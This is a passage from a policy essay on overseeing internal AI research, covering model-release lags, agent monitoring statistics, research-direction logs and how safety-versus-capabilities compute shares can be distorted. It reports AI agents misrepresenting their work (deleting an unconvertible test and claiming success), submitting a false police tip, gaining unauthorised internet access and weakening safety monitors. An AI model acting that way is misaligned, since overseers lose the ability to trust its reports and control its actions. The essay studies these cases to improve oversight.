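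Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, proposes a rule that would avoid both problems by letting companies use only publicly released models for their own research. Brinton estimates from a chart by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's internal models were about five points ahead of its public ones on a capability index between late February and late September 2026. Anyone can check whether a model is public, but the rule would reward companies for releasing models early. In November Anthropic was holding back general release of new frontier models while it improved its misuse filters, and under Brinton's rule it could not have used those models for its own research in the meantime.

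### Anthropic's 14 days

Anthropic's own lag, which Amodei announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026, is much shorter. It covers the first 14 days after Anthropic trains each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", according to the commitment Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Safety work is exempt, so each such model in effect gets a whitelist for those two weeks.

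Anthropic decides what falls under the exemption. The essay suggests that an evaluator could judge this, but Tech Trenches points out that the essay doesn't say anyone checks the 14-day wait, records which jobs used the new model or publishes that record. Amodei also recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen, and writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may extend its own wait over time.

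The commitment doesn't specify when training ends or how much better a model must be to advance the frontier. annawang's proposal is more precise on both points. The wait begins when the company gives an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. It applies to a whole family of models once any checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, and a company that wrongly claims otherwise faces a penalty. Training can continue during the wait. The wait would initially last ten days and might later rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving many agents or very long tasks, take time to appear.

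annawang also allows less during the wait. The company may test the new model for safety but may not use it for anything else, so it could check whether the model is honest but couldn't have it run the honesty experiment. That is a much easier line to police than Anthropic's, at the price of keeping the best available researcher off safety work for a while.

Most of the criticism has been about the 14-day length. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's approach to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85, and he thinks the car should stop.

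Forecasts support the complaint that two weeks is short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, projects that 14-day waits would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

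Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland also stresses the uncertainty and makes the generous assumption that the longer wait applies to every small improvement in a model. Even so, the delays are far shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei earlier said could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days later. If models finished training at about that pace, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of capabilities research for less than a third of the time before a successor replaced it, while a 60-day wait would keep it out until after it had been replaced.

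The value of waiting a few weeks depends on how far away safe methods are. Amodei thinks good choices can make the risks very small, though the AI commentator thezvi complains that he asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement, in which case 14 or even 90 days would be far too short. But Lifland still calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and sees value in practising the technique. The practice would be more useful if Anthropic published how often its staff asked to use a new model during the wait, and how many of those requests were hard to classify.

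### Lessons from biology and chemistry

Apollo Research's primer on internal deployment looks for lessons in biology, chemistry and other industries that limit access and use inside an organisation, before anything reaches a customer. American rules for biology and chemistry set such limits in different ways.

The US rules on "select agents", a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, restrict users, materials and tasks. A laboratory must register before it holds a listed pathogen, and the registration covers only specific pathogens and work. Each person with access must be cleared through a security check. A few experiments need separate approval in advance, such as deliberately making a pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors use against it. Registrations and clearances last at most three years.

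That is close to a whitelist with named users, exceptions and expiry dates, and it shows that serious research can continue under one. But pathogens are easier to control because they are stored in freezers and take effort to move. A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, each on a different task, so a clearance system designed for a few hundred scientists would have to make decisions far faster.

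Biology has also faced the problem that rules about who can handle a virus don't settle who can use the resulting knowledge. In 2011, two teams made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between ferrets. A US advisory board first asked for key details to be withheld from publication, then reversed itself, and both papers appeared in 2012.

The US Toxic Substances Control Act imposes a waiting period similar to a model lag, but it exempts small-scale research. A company must generally notify the government at least 90 days before it manufactures a new chemical, unless it makes only small quantities solely for research under a qualified person's supervision. The exemption makes sense for chemicals because a few grams in a laboratory expose far fewer people than tonnes on the market. A new AI model, however, may have its widest access to code and chips inside the company that built it, and research is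 the use that a model lag is meant to delay. An AI law with the same exemption would leave out most of what the agents do.

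## Logging what the agents work on

A log with the right information can show whether an agent kept to the approved question and where the results went afterwards, which a task whitelist can't do because it takes effect before research starts. Companies could keep three records for this purpose.

A transcript records what one agent did in one session, including the request, the commands it ran and their results. According to *The Agentic Runtime*, Anthropic's cloud service for running agents, launched in April 2026, stores every event in an append-only log, which the system can add to but can't rewrite.

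A job record shows what ran on which chips, for how long and under whose name, but it rarely shows what the job was for.

A research-direction log also records the purpose of the work. For the honesty experiment, the entry might list the research question (whether training a small model to admit ignorance reduces false claims) and the recipient (the safety team).

Building the log from job records and session transcripts is better than asking researchers to write the entries, because their entries would contain only stated purposes. Links between job records show which sessions and jobs belong to the same project. The transcripts, especially the opening request and any plan the agent wrote, show what the project was for. An AI system could draft each entry, and the project's owner could correct it. A reviewer who doubted an entry could compare it with what ran.

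### The fields in a job record

Dean and Larsen propose that each company keep a database of all the compute it uses, with the chip-hours for every workload. The other fields depend on the type of work.

| Field | Research and development | Serving customers | Internal use of models | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Owner | API key or login | API key | Owner |
| Chip type and time window | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
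| Model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data | Code and datasets | Tokens | Tokens | Tokens |
| Transcript | No | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions |
| Whether the output feeds into training | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Links | Jobs and agents it started, and the agent that started it | None | Research jobs it launched | Workloads it monitors |

An API key is a credential that identifies an account, and tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The exceptions are for zero data retention, an arrangement under which the company doesn't keep the text of a session.

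The field on training deserves attention because a company could use transcripts of agents doing good safety research to train its next research agent. Those transcripts are also examples of good research in general, so training on them would make the next model more capable even if every task in them was on the whitelist.

The database doesn't record which research question each job served. The closest the proposal comes is requiring the company to publish short descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. A research-direction log would describe every project, including those classified as capabilities research.

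### Following one project through the entries

The links make it possible to recover a project's purpose. In this invented example, the honesty experiment produces three entries and a later project produces two more.

| Entry | Type | Owner | Contents | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Internal use of a model | Safety researcher | Asks an agent to reduce false claims in a small model; links to B and C | 20 |
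| B | Research job | Safety researcher | Code that writes the dataset "honesty-1"; started by the agent in A | 40 |
| C | Research job | Safety researcher | Trains the small model on "honesty-1"; started by the agent in A | 300 |
| D | Internal use of a model | Product engineer | Asks another agent to make the flagship model more reliable at long coding jobs; links to E | 50 |
| E | Research job | Product engineer | Trains the flagship model on coding data and "honesty-1"; started by the agent in D | 60,000 |

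A reviewer would probably start with E, because it used by far the most compute. E contains only code and datasets, but it links back to the agent in D, whose transcript includes the reason for the run. The reviewer can use the dataset's name to find B, and then use B to find the original request in A. The reviewer then learns that a safety project of 360 chip-hours supplied part of a capabilities project more than 160 times its size.

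The engineer could break this trail without meaning to. A renamed copy of the dataset would no longer match B, although a fingerprint of its contents would still identify it. If the engineer read the safety team's report and had an agent write new examples in the same style, no field in the database would connect the two projects. The only clue might be a sentence in D's transcript, such as a request to try the method from the report. A log can therefore reveal some capability spillover, but finding none in the log is weak evidence that none occurred.

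### What companies already monitor

Anthropic published three measurements of how well it oversees its agents, covering the share of activity it monitors, the time to review and the rate of flags. The figures cover its most-used internal platform in August 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that an AI monitor screens every action before it runs, usually within seconds. The monitor blocked one in 47,000 of the agents' decisions, or at least 21,000 of the more than one billion they made that month.

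Another monitor reads the transcripts afterwards, partly to find problems that develop slowly across several agents. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for more automated review, and people review about 50 of the most serious cases. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the flag rate as one or two per 1,000, which implies that the monitor reads 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and that people see roughly one in every one to two million.

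OpenAI's monitoring is slower but nearly as broad. In June, Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reported that OpenAI reviewed about 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic, around 30 minutes after the activity occurred. The delay matters little for tracking research direction, because research programmes take much longer than that, but an agent can do a lot of damage in 30 minutes.

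The high coverage doesn't show how much the monitors catch. To test them, companies write fake transcripts of an agent doing something harmful and count how many the monitor flags. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic reports this count without saying how many of the fakes reach a human reviewer. With 100,000 flags and 50 human reviews a week, the later filters discard nearly everything, so the number that reach a reviewer matters more than the number flagged. GovAI also wants companies to report the time from an attack to its detection, and the share of output they monitor in each kind of deployment.

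These monitors also look for misconduct rather than capabilities research. A security monitor would have nothing to flag if an agent spent a month improving the flagship model's training data, exactly as its manager asked. A system that already reads every transcript could also record which question the agent was working on, which would make it useful for a research-direction log. None of the published oversight figures covers which questions agents work on.

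### The Future of Life Institute's survey

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, has asked companies which safeguards they require before using a new model widely internally. The options include logging all inputs and outputs and keeping them for at least 30 days, analysing all internal use for abnormal activity, and live monitoring that can replace suspicious outputs. The table compares the answers the institute collected in mid-2025 with those in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July.

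| Company | Mid-2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Referred to its safety framework | Referred to its monitoring of coding agents |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 30-day logging, analysis and live monitoring | Apparently the same |
| xAI | 30-day logging only | Did not take part |
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta | No published answer | No published answer |

In a late 2025 edition between those two, the Future of Life Institute listed five companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI again referred to its framework. Only one company ticked 30-day logging, and none ticked analysis or live monitoring. One company replied that its approach was "nuanced" and depended on the product and the use.

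The survey is a poor guide to what companies do. Anthropic has no published answer in the July table, yet by August it was screening every agent action on its main platform. Z.ai ticked all three boxes, but nobody outside the company has confirmed its answers. The answers better show how little companies will commit to in writing. Even a company that ticked every box would have promised only to keep transcripts and look for abnormal behaviour. Capabilities research is normal at an AI company, so such checks may not flag it.

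### How much people can read

People can't review all the logs directly. Suppose 30,000 agents each produce one record an hour, or 720,000 records a day. If a record takes five minutes to read, one person can read 96 in an eight-hour day, so reading everything would take 7,500 people. Anthropic has a little over 3,500 employees, according to Inc. Russia. A 1 percent sample would need 75 reviewers. A large AI company could afford that many, but it would be hard to spare 75 people able to judge frontier research.

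A 1 percent sample is better than it sounds for checking research direction. The chance of picking at least one record from a project with *n* records is

*1 − 0.99ⁿ*

One agent working around the clock produces 24 records a day, and the sample would include at least one of them 21 percent of the time. Over a week, that chance rises to 82 percent. Capabilities research that matters usually takes many agents many days, so a random sample would almost certainly include some of its records. But the reviewer would also have to recognise the research from a single hour's record, which might show only an agent fixing a data loader.

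The best practical argument for a research-direction log is that reviewing whole projects solves that problem and needs far fewer people. Anthropic's weak-to-strong study took 800 agent-hours. If that were typical, a day's 720,000 agent-hours would amount to 900 projects, and ten people could read a log entry on every project, at five minutes per entry.

Employees are already too short of time to watch their own agents instead of relying on logs. Fortin (2026), in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, summarises Anthropic's October study of its own workforce. By August, agents were working six hours for every hour their users worked. Agents in interactive sessions spent about 80 percent of the time waiting for a person to answer. Reading everything the agents wrote would take even non-technical staff more than half the working week, so employees will approve things they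 haven't read.

Professional reviewers may not be able to sustain the work either. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) cite a burnout rate of 71 percent among staff in cybersecurity operations centres, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. They also warn that storing and processing every step an agent takes can become impractical for an ordinary business such as a bank. Cost is a weaker excuse for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have AI systems reading nearly all of these records.

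### What automated summaries add and miss

To review 900 projects, ten people need an AI system to condense the transcripts into short entries. A good summariser could also group sessions from different teams that use the same dataset, detect when a project's third week no longer resembles its request, and translate an agent's shorthand into language an outsider can follow.

The easiest way to write a summary is to copy the agent's own account of its work, but that account is sometimes false. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2 percent. In one session, an agent updating a set of software tests deleted a test it couldn't convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. The deletion would appear in a summary based on the agent's commands, but not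 in one based on its closing message.

Human reviewers have the same weakness. The analysis that Help Net Security covered, by researchers at the University of Oxford and the non-profit SaferAI, found that people who review an agent's code also receive the agent's explanation of it, and tend to accept its stated intention. Reviewers of a research-direction log would likewise tend to accept whatever purpose the agent or its user had written down. They could guard against this by reading the code and data before the explanation.

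An accurate summary can also leave out the most important detail. "Trained a small model to express uncertainty" describes the honesty experiment fairly but omits that the team sent the dataset to the product group. A summariser is unlikely to include that unless it is instructed to record recipients. Fixed fields for recipients, datasets and any reuse in training would help more than better prose, as would having people regularly check a random sample of entries against the full transcripts and publish how often the two disagree.

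Logging what agents work on depends on transcripts that make sense, because much of the evidence about an agent's purpose is in its written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than the UK AI Security Institute had expected.

### When nobody looks in time

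Keeping a record doesn't ensure that anyone reads it promptly. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set it to invent and perform example tasks on random webpages. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and making purchases, but not submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

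Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic stopped the automated testing only when it discovered the incident.

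Anthropic could quote what Claude had typed into the form, so some record of the session evidently survived. If the company had kept logs for exactly 30 days, it would have deleted that record in mid-August, six weeks before anyone noticed the problem. An earlier case took even longer to find. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes how the company searched old records for cybersecurity tests in which its models had gained unauthorised internet access. One incident from January didn't come to light until August. Thirty days is too short, and a year would be a more sensible minimum for research records, since it can take that long to see which results ended up in a product.

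Reviews of research direction also need to be frequent. Nine agents finished the weak-to-strong study in five days, so most projects like it would be over before a monthly committee met. A weekly review seems about right, with an immediate alert when a project passes a set amount of compute.

Somebody also needs the authority to act on a review's findings. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers searched public documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for the person or team with the power to pause, restrict or reroute a model, and found none named. The companies may have assigned the job privately, but a third party reading the log would still not know whom to contact.

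In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. People and agents should therefore be unable to edit or switch off the logs that cover their work.

### Who may read the logs

Transcripts reveal a lot about the staff. Inc. Russia reports that non-technical employees at Anthropic have personal agents that monitor their email and calendars and compile to-do lists from their messages. A full log of those sessions would include private remarks by colleagues who never used the agent. Logs would also show how long each researcher took and how many bad ideas they tried. If managers could use the logs for performance reviews, researchers would soon learn to word their requests carefully, and the logs would become less accurate.

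A company can reduce this problem by having reviewers read the research-direction log first and open a transcript only when an entry looks doubtful. It could also record who opened which transcript and why, and ban using the logs to judge staff. It could leave personal assistants that never launch a research job out of the log.

Zero data retention is a harder exception. It makes sense for a hospital or a bank that doesn't want an AI company to keep its data. But Dean and Larsen's table also allows for internal sessions without a transcript. A reviewer who followed the links to such a session would find the model, the time and the number of tokens, but not the purpose. A company that wants a credible log shouldn't let its own research agents work under that exception.

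Trade secrets are the strongest reason to limit who reads the log, because a list of every question a company is investigating would be very valuable to its rivals. When the evaluator METR reported in November on the pace of AI development at Anthropic, Anthropic removed much of the detail. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He conceded that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. The second reason has merit, because a public log of successful capabilities research would speed up the work that the controls are meant to slow.

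*Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that companies share some sensitive measurements only with governments or outside auditors. A similar arrangement would suit these records. A small internal team could read the transcripts, auditors bound to secrecy could read the whole research-direction log and request particular transcripts, and the public could see a compute split and some sample descriptions. Those descriptions would be hard to word. "Research on supervising stronger models" reveals nothing to a competitor, but it could describe either the weak-to-strong study or a project to train a better coding agent, and the public could not tell which.

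## Reporting how compute is split between safety and capabilities

A public compute report summarizes a company's private records in a few percentages. It reveals much less than a research-direction log, so a company has less reason to refuse to publish the report. Anthropic has already published some of the figures such a report would contain. Most readers will look for the safety share, but that figure is the most sensitive to small changes in what the company counts.

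### From chip-hours to percentages

Dean and Larsen describe the method in the most detail. The company first uses its job records to add up the chip-hours of everything it ran.

It then has to convert them to a common unit, because an hour on one chip can do as much computing as several hours on another. The sample database in the proposal mixes four kinds of chip from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Dean and Larsen suggest a unit such as the "H100-equivalent", named after an Nvidia chip. One research job in the sample used 96,000 hours on the GB200, a newer Nvidia model. If a GB200 does the work of 2.5 H100s, that job used 240,000 H100-hours.

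The conversion ratio depends on which measure of chip performance the company uses. Amazon's Trainium2 chip has about 0.67 times the H100's peak speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, but about 0.87 times its memory bandwidth (the rate at which it can fetch data). Suppose capabilities research used 100,000 hours on H100s and safety research used 10,000 hours on Trainium2 chips. Safety's share of compute would be 6.3 percent by arithmetic speed and 8 percent by bandwidth. Both figures are valid, since arithmetic speed tends to limit training and bandwidth often limits serving. A company should therefore publish its ratios, as Dean and Larsen recommend, and recalculate its old figures if it changes them.

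Next, AI classifiers and people sort the work into capabilities and non-capabilities under Dean and Larsen's strict rule.

The company also estimates its idle compute, which covers hot spares (machines kept ready in case others fail), downtime and new racks that haven't started work. Idle chips leave no job records, so the company has to infer the figure from the compute those records don't account for. In Dean and Larsen's example, 7 percent of compute is idle and 4 percent goes to non-capabilities research. A company that secretly ran experiments on "idle" chips could therefore hide more compute than its whole safety programme used.

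Finally, the company publishes the shares in a report, perhaps every two weeks. The report would also explain the method, estimate the error rate, list possible mistakes and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and include the 30 or so descriptions of randomly sampled non-capabilities projects.

Weighting the sample by compute makes it hard to hide one big capabilities project among many small safety ones. If a mislabelled project uses a share *p* of the non-capabilities compute, the chance that at least one of 30 independent draws picks it is

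*1 − (1 − p)³⁰*

A project using a tenth of the compute has a 96 percent chance of appearing in any one fortnightly report, but a project using a hundredth has only a 26 percent chance. Over a year of reports, even the smaller project would almost certainly appear if it kept running. Someone would still have to recognise it from the company's own description.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their compute split where false statements are punishable, ideally in their financial disclosures or a report required by regulation. They expect chief executives and boards to check the figures much more carefully if they could be liable for them. That seems right, but a report can mislead without anyone lying. A company might do capabilities research on somebody else's chips, or its staff might gradually loosen their definition of safety work. Dean and Larsen want each report to state explicitly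 that the company is doing neither.

### One company, five safety shares

In the example disclosure, serving customers uses 19 percent of all compute. Another 2 percent both serves customers and contributes to training, for instance because the company trains on those conversations. Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse, use 4 percent. Capabilities research uses 64 percent and non-capabilities research uses 4 percent. The remaining 7 percent is idle.

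If all the non-capabilities research is safety research, the company could report any of the first four safety shares below without changing how it uses its chips. To report the fifth, it would only have to relabel a tenth of its capabilities research.

| What the company counts as safety | What it divides by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research (4) | All compute (100) | 4% |
| Safety research (4) | All research (68) | 5.9% |
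| Safety research and classifiers (8) | All compute (100) | 8% |
| Safety research and classifiers (8) | All research and classifiers (72) | 11.1% |
| Safety research and a tenth of capabilities research (10.4) | All research (68) | 15.3% |

The 5.9 percent figure is the most useful of these for judging what research agents work on, because a share of all compute falls whenever the company buys chips to serve more customers, even if its research doesn't change.

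Classifiers should have their own line in the report. They are a safety measure, and leaving them out would understate how much compute the company uses to prevent harm. But the compute they need grows with customer traffic. If the company in the example bought enough chips to serve twice as much traffic, and its misuse checks doubled too, the 11.1 percent would become 15.8 percent, and the company would look more committed to safety research even though it had done no more of it.

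The 2 percent that feeds into training is small in this example, but without a separate line for it, a company could produce training data through its customer service and report all of the compute as serving customers. Dean and Larsen's summary of the same example gives capabilities as 66 percent, which appears to include this 2 percent. Using that figure lowers the safety share of research slightly, to 5.7 percent.

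The relabelling in the last row shows how fragile the safety share is. If *S* is safety research, *C* is capabilities research and *f* is the fraction of *C* that the company relabels, the reported share is

*(S + fC) / (S + C)*

With *S* = 4, *C* = 64 and *f* = 0.1, this gives 10.4/68, or 15.3 percent. Moving one-sixteenth of capabilities research into the safety category would double the reported share. A company could do this by reclassifying its existing work on reward gaming, weak-to-strong supervision and cheaper monitors, all of which people can honestly call safety research.

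The sampled descriptions would expose crude relabelling. After the relabelling, 6.4 of the 10.4 points of "safety" compute would really be capabilities research, so on average about 18 of the 30 descriptions would concern relabelled work. Any informed reader would notice if these included training runs for a coding product, but if they were all about reward gaming, readers would again be arguing over what counts as safety research.

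The capabilities share is much harder to distort. The same relabelling lowers it from 94 to 85 percent of research, which still makes the company's priorities clear. Dean and Larsen also describe a company that has deliberately slowed down, where capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 percent of all compute and serving customers rises to 51 percent. Reclassifying borderline projects could not plausibly account for a fall that large. Dean and Larsen hope for an error rate of about 6 percent. If that means six points of all compute, the fall would still be clearly visible, but the error would be larger than the entire 4 percent for safety research.

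A compute report can be good evidence that a company has moved most of its chips out of capabilities research, but poor evidence that it has increased safety research from 4 to 6 percent of its compute.

### Anthropic's week in July

Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety, based on a snapshot of 13 to 20 July 2026. This is close to the 5.9 percent in Dean and Larsen's example, but the two figures use different definitions.

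Anthropic's safety category included alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). When compute advanced safety and capabilities equally, Anthropic counted it as capabilities work, Soni reports in the Reuters story *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic also left out the compute for its safety classifiers, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026).

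For these reasons Anthropic calls the estimate conservative, which is fair for classifiers and evenly mixed projects. But "equally" does not cover a project that is mostly about safety and also makes models somewhat more capable. Anthropic, which did the labelling itself, may have counted such projects as safety, while Dean and Larsen's rule would count them as capabilities. The 6 percent could therefore be too low by one reasonable standard and too high by another.

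Anthropic gave a second figure, 12 percent, and news outlets disagree about what it measures. Soni reported that the safety share rose to 12 percent for research carried out by AI. Infobae, IT之家 and Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, interpreted it the same way. But according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, AI-driven research accounted for 12 percent of research compute. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote that between 6 and 12 percent of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

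Soni's reading is very probably correct. Four outlets writing in four languages arrived at it within about a day of the announcement, whereas the EconoTimes article came more than five weeks later. Ghaffary's phrase "depending on the type of research" also fits Soni's reading, although Ghaffary's version wrongly describes safety research as monitoring and makes research compute sound like all compute. Because professional reporters interpreted the same two percentages in three different ways, a compute report should state the denominator next to every share.

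On Soni's reading, about 12 percent of the compute for AI-driven research went to safety, but on the EconoTimes reading, the figure doesn't show what the research agents worked on.

Some arithmetic gives a little more. Let *x* be the part of research compute that went to AI-driven research. The agents' safety work then used 0.12*x* of all research compute, which can't exceed the 0.06 that went to safety in total. So *x* was at most about half. If it was a quarter, the safety share of the remaining research was

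*(0.06 − 0.12 × 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.04*

In that case, AI-driven research was three times as heavily weighted towards safety as other research. This gap could arise even if managers weren't steering agents towards safety. Large training runs use enormous amounts of compute and probably still have people in charge, while safety experiments are often small enough to hand to an agent.

One week's figures are also a weak basis for judging a company. If a big training run ended in Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities research could fall from 64 to 40 percent of all compute while the freed chips served customers. Safety research would still use 4 percent of all compute, but its share of research compute would rise from 5.9 to 9.1 percent. Fortnightly reports would still fluctuate like this, but readers could see the pattern and average over it. Companies could also publish an index of the amount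 of safety compute, with the first report set at 100, so that readers could tell growth in safety research from a drop in other research.

Anthropic plans to keep publishing these measurements and expects the numbers to shift if companies coordinate a slowdown. The July snapshot is therefore most useful as a baseline, provided the definitions stay the same.

The right level is much less clear. Anthropic correctly points out that safety research often needs less compute than training frontier models. Its weak-to-strong study had a trivial cost compared with a flagship training run. Six percent might be all the compute that safety researchers can use, or it might leave them waiting for chips half the time. A company could settle this quite easily by reporting how long safety jobs wait in the queue compared with other research jobs, and how much of the compute they request safety teams receive.

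### One pool of chips

In October 2026, Anthropic filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, to sell shares to the public (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 27 October 2026). In the filing, Anthropic describes its compute as one fungible pool, which it assesses in total and not by workload. "Fungible" means that the same chips can answer customers' questions in the afternoon and train a model overnight.

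Investors can therefore learn what the pool costs but not how much of it goes to safety research. US accounting rules require companies to disclose their total research and development costs, but not to divide that total between safety and capabilities, and a financial auditor has no reason to ask what a particular training job was for. If compute reports became part of financial disclosures, as Dean and Larsen want, Anthropic would need a second set of records, built up from individual jobs, alongside its ordinary accounts.

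This is consistent with the July snapshot, since a company can manage its chips as one pool and still log what runs on them. But it suggests that the 6 percent was calculated separately from the financial accounts that investors rely on. An ordinary financial audit would be unlikely to catch an error in the safety share, because the error wouldn't make the compute bill wrong.

A shared pool also makes the split easy to change. If customer demand surged, managers could take chips from safety experiments within hours, and the change would not appear in the accounts. Outsiders could not detect it by checking the size of a safety cluster each month, because there is no separate cluster. A dedicated cluster would be easier to observe and would make a promise of safety compute more credible, but it would be expensive because its chips would sit idle whenever the safety team had little to run.

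Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). This is convincing for total compute. Buying and running chips produces purchase orders, leases and electricity bills, which outsiders can compare with a company's compute report. If the report covered only four-fifths of the chips the company paid for, someone could ask about the rest. But the electricity bill is the same whether a chip is testing a model for deception or improving its coding, so the split between safety and capabilities is far less verifiable than the total.

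### Other figures worth reporting

The compute split doesn't show how far AI has replaced people in each kind of research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by researchers at GovAI and the University of Oxford, includes a metric that would help, the capital share of research spending. This is the part that pays for things like chips instead of people's work. A rising share would be one sign that AI is taking over research, but it could also rise because chips became more expensive or training runs grew.

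The metric would be more informative if companies calculated it separately for safety and capabilities. If the capital share rose quickly in capabilities research and hardly at all in safety research, that would support the concern that automation is helping capabilities research more. People outside the companies currently can't check whether this is happening.

The figures GovAI wants on monitoring coverage and detection times for internal deployments would fit well alongside the compute split. Readers could then see, for example, whether agents on capabilities projects used most of the compute and whether the company monitored them as closely as agents on safety projects.

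A compute report may also need more categories than safety and capabilities. IFP wants companies to move resources out of risky automated research, and those resources could go to customers, safety research, building applications, or making society more resilient. Dean and Larsen's example has a line for customers but none for applications, so if a company followed IFP's advice by building new applications, that work might be counted as capabilities research.

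### Figures for the public and figures for regulators

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests reporting some metrics only to governments or auditors. The hard part is deciding which ones, because a company that chooses for itself will probably withhold too much from the public.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an idea of how much such reporting might reveal. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

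If compute reports were redacted in the same way, the public would see "6 percent" but have little means of judging it. That would be acceptable only if someone independent had seen the redacted material. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to interpret it. So publishing everything would have let more people take part in the argument without ending it.

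Companies can sensibly decide what to publish by asking whether a figure would help a rival build better models. A rival who knew that a company spends 64 percent of its compute on capabilities research wouldn't learn how to do that research. The conversion ratios, the definitions and the error rate wouldn't help either, so all of these should be public along with the split. Only regulators and auditors should see a list of capabilities projects with the compute for each, because it would reveal which ideas the company takes seriously.

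Whether to publish the absolute number of chip-hours is harder to decide. Rivals would like to know it, but investors in a listed company can already estimate it from the company's spending. Publishing an index that starts at 100 instead would give the public most of the benefit while revealing less. A company should also follow METR's practice of listing whatever it withholds and stating who has seen it.

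### What other companies publish

No other leading company appears to publish a regular split of its research compute between safety and capabilities. OpenAI's figures on its agents describe heavy automation in some detail, but none separates safety research from the rest. According to Soni, OpenAI also promised in September to publish regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour, and it began with six cases. These show how its agents go wrong, but not how much compute the company uses to prevent it.

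If a company doesn't report its compute split, anyone can count its safety papers instead, without its permission. The count is close to useless as a measure of priorities, though a company that publishes no safety research for a year probably deserves some suspicion.

The main problem with counting papers is that companies have good commercial reasons to keep successful capabilities research secret and reputational reasons to publish safety research. A company that spent 95 percent of its research compute on capabilities could still publish mostly safety papers. Counting papers also misses safety work that never becomes a paper, such as testing a model before release or repairing a monitor, and treats a week of small experiments the same as a year-long programme.

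Research agents make paper counts even less reliable, because they can write papers at almost no cost. The agents in Anthropic's August study of alignment failures wrote a short paper for each of their 1,601 methods. Measured by number of papers, that study would outweigh years of work by a human safety team.

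## Minimum safety shares and compulsory publication

A company that reports how it splits its compute can still give safety research as little as it likes. A safety floor would require a minimum share, but it would also give the company a stronger reason to relabel capabilities work as safety. Relabelling in a voluntary report only improves the company's image, while relabelling under a floor lets it keep more chips for its next model. Because relabelling a small part of capabilities research can double the reported safety share, a floor that relied on the company's own labels would achieve very little.

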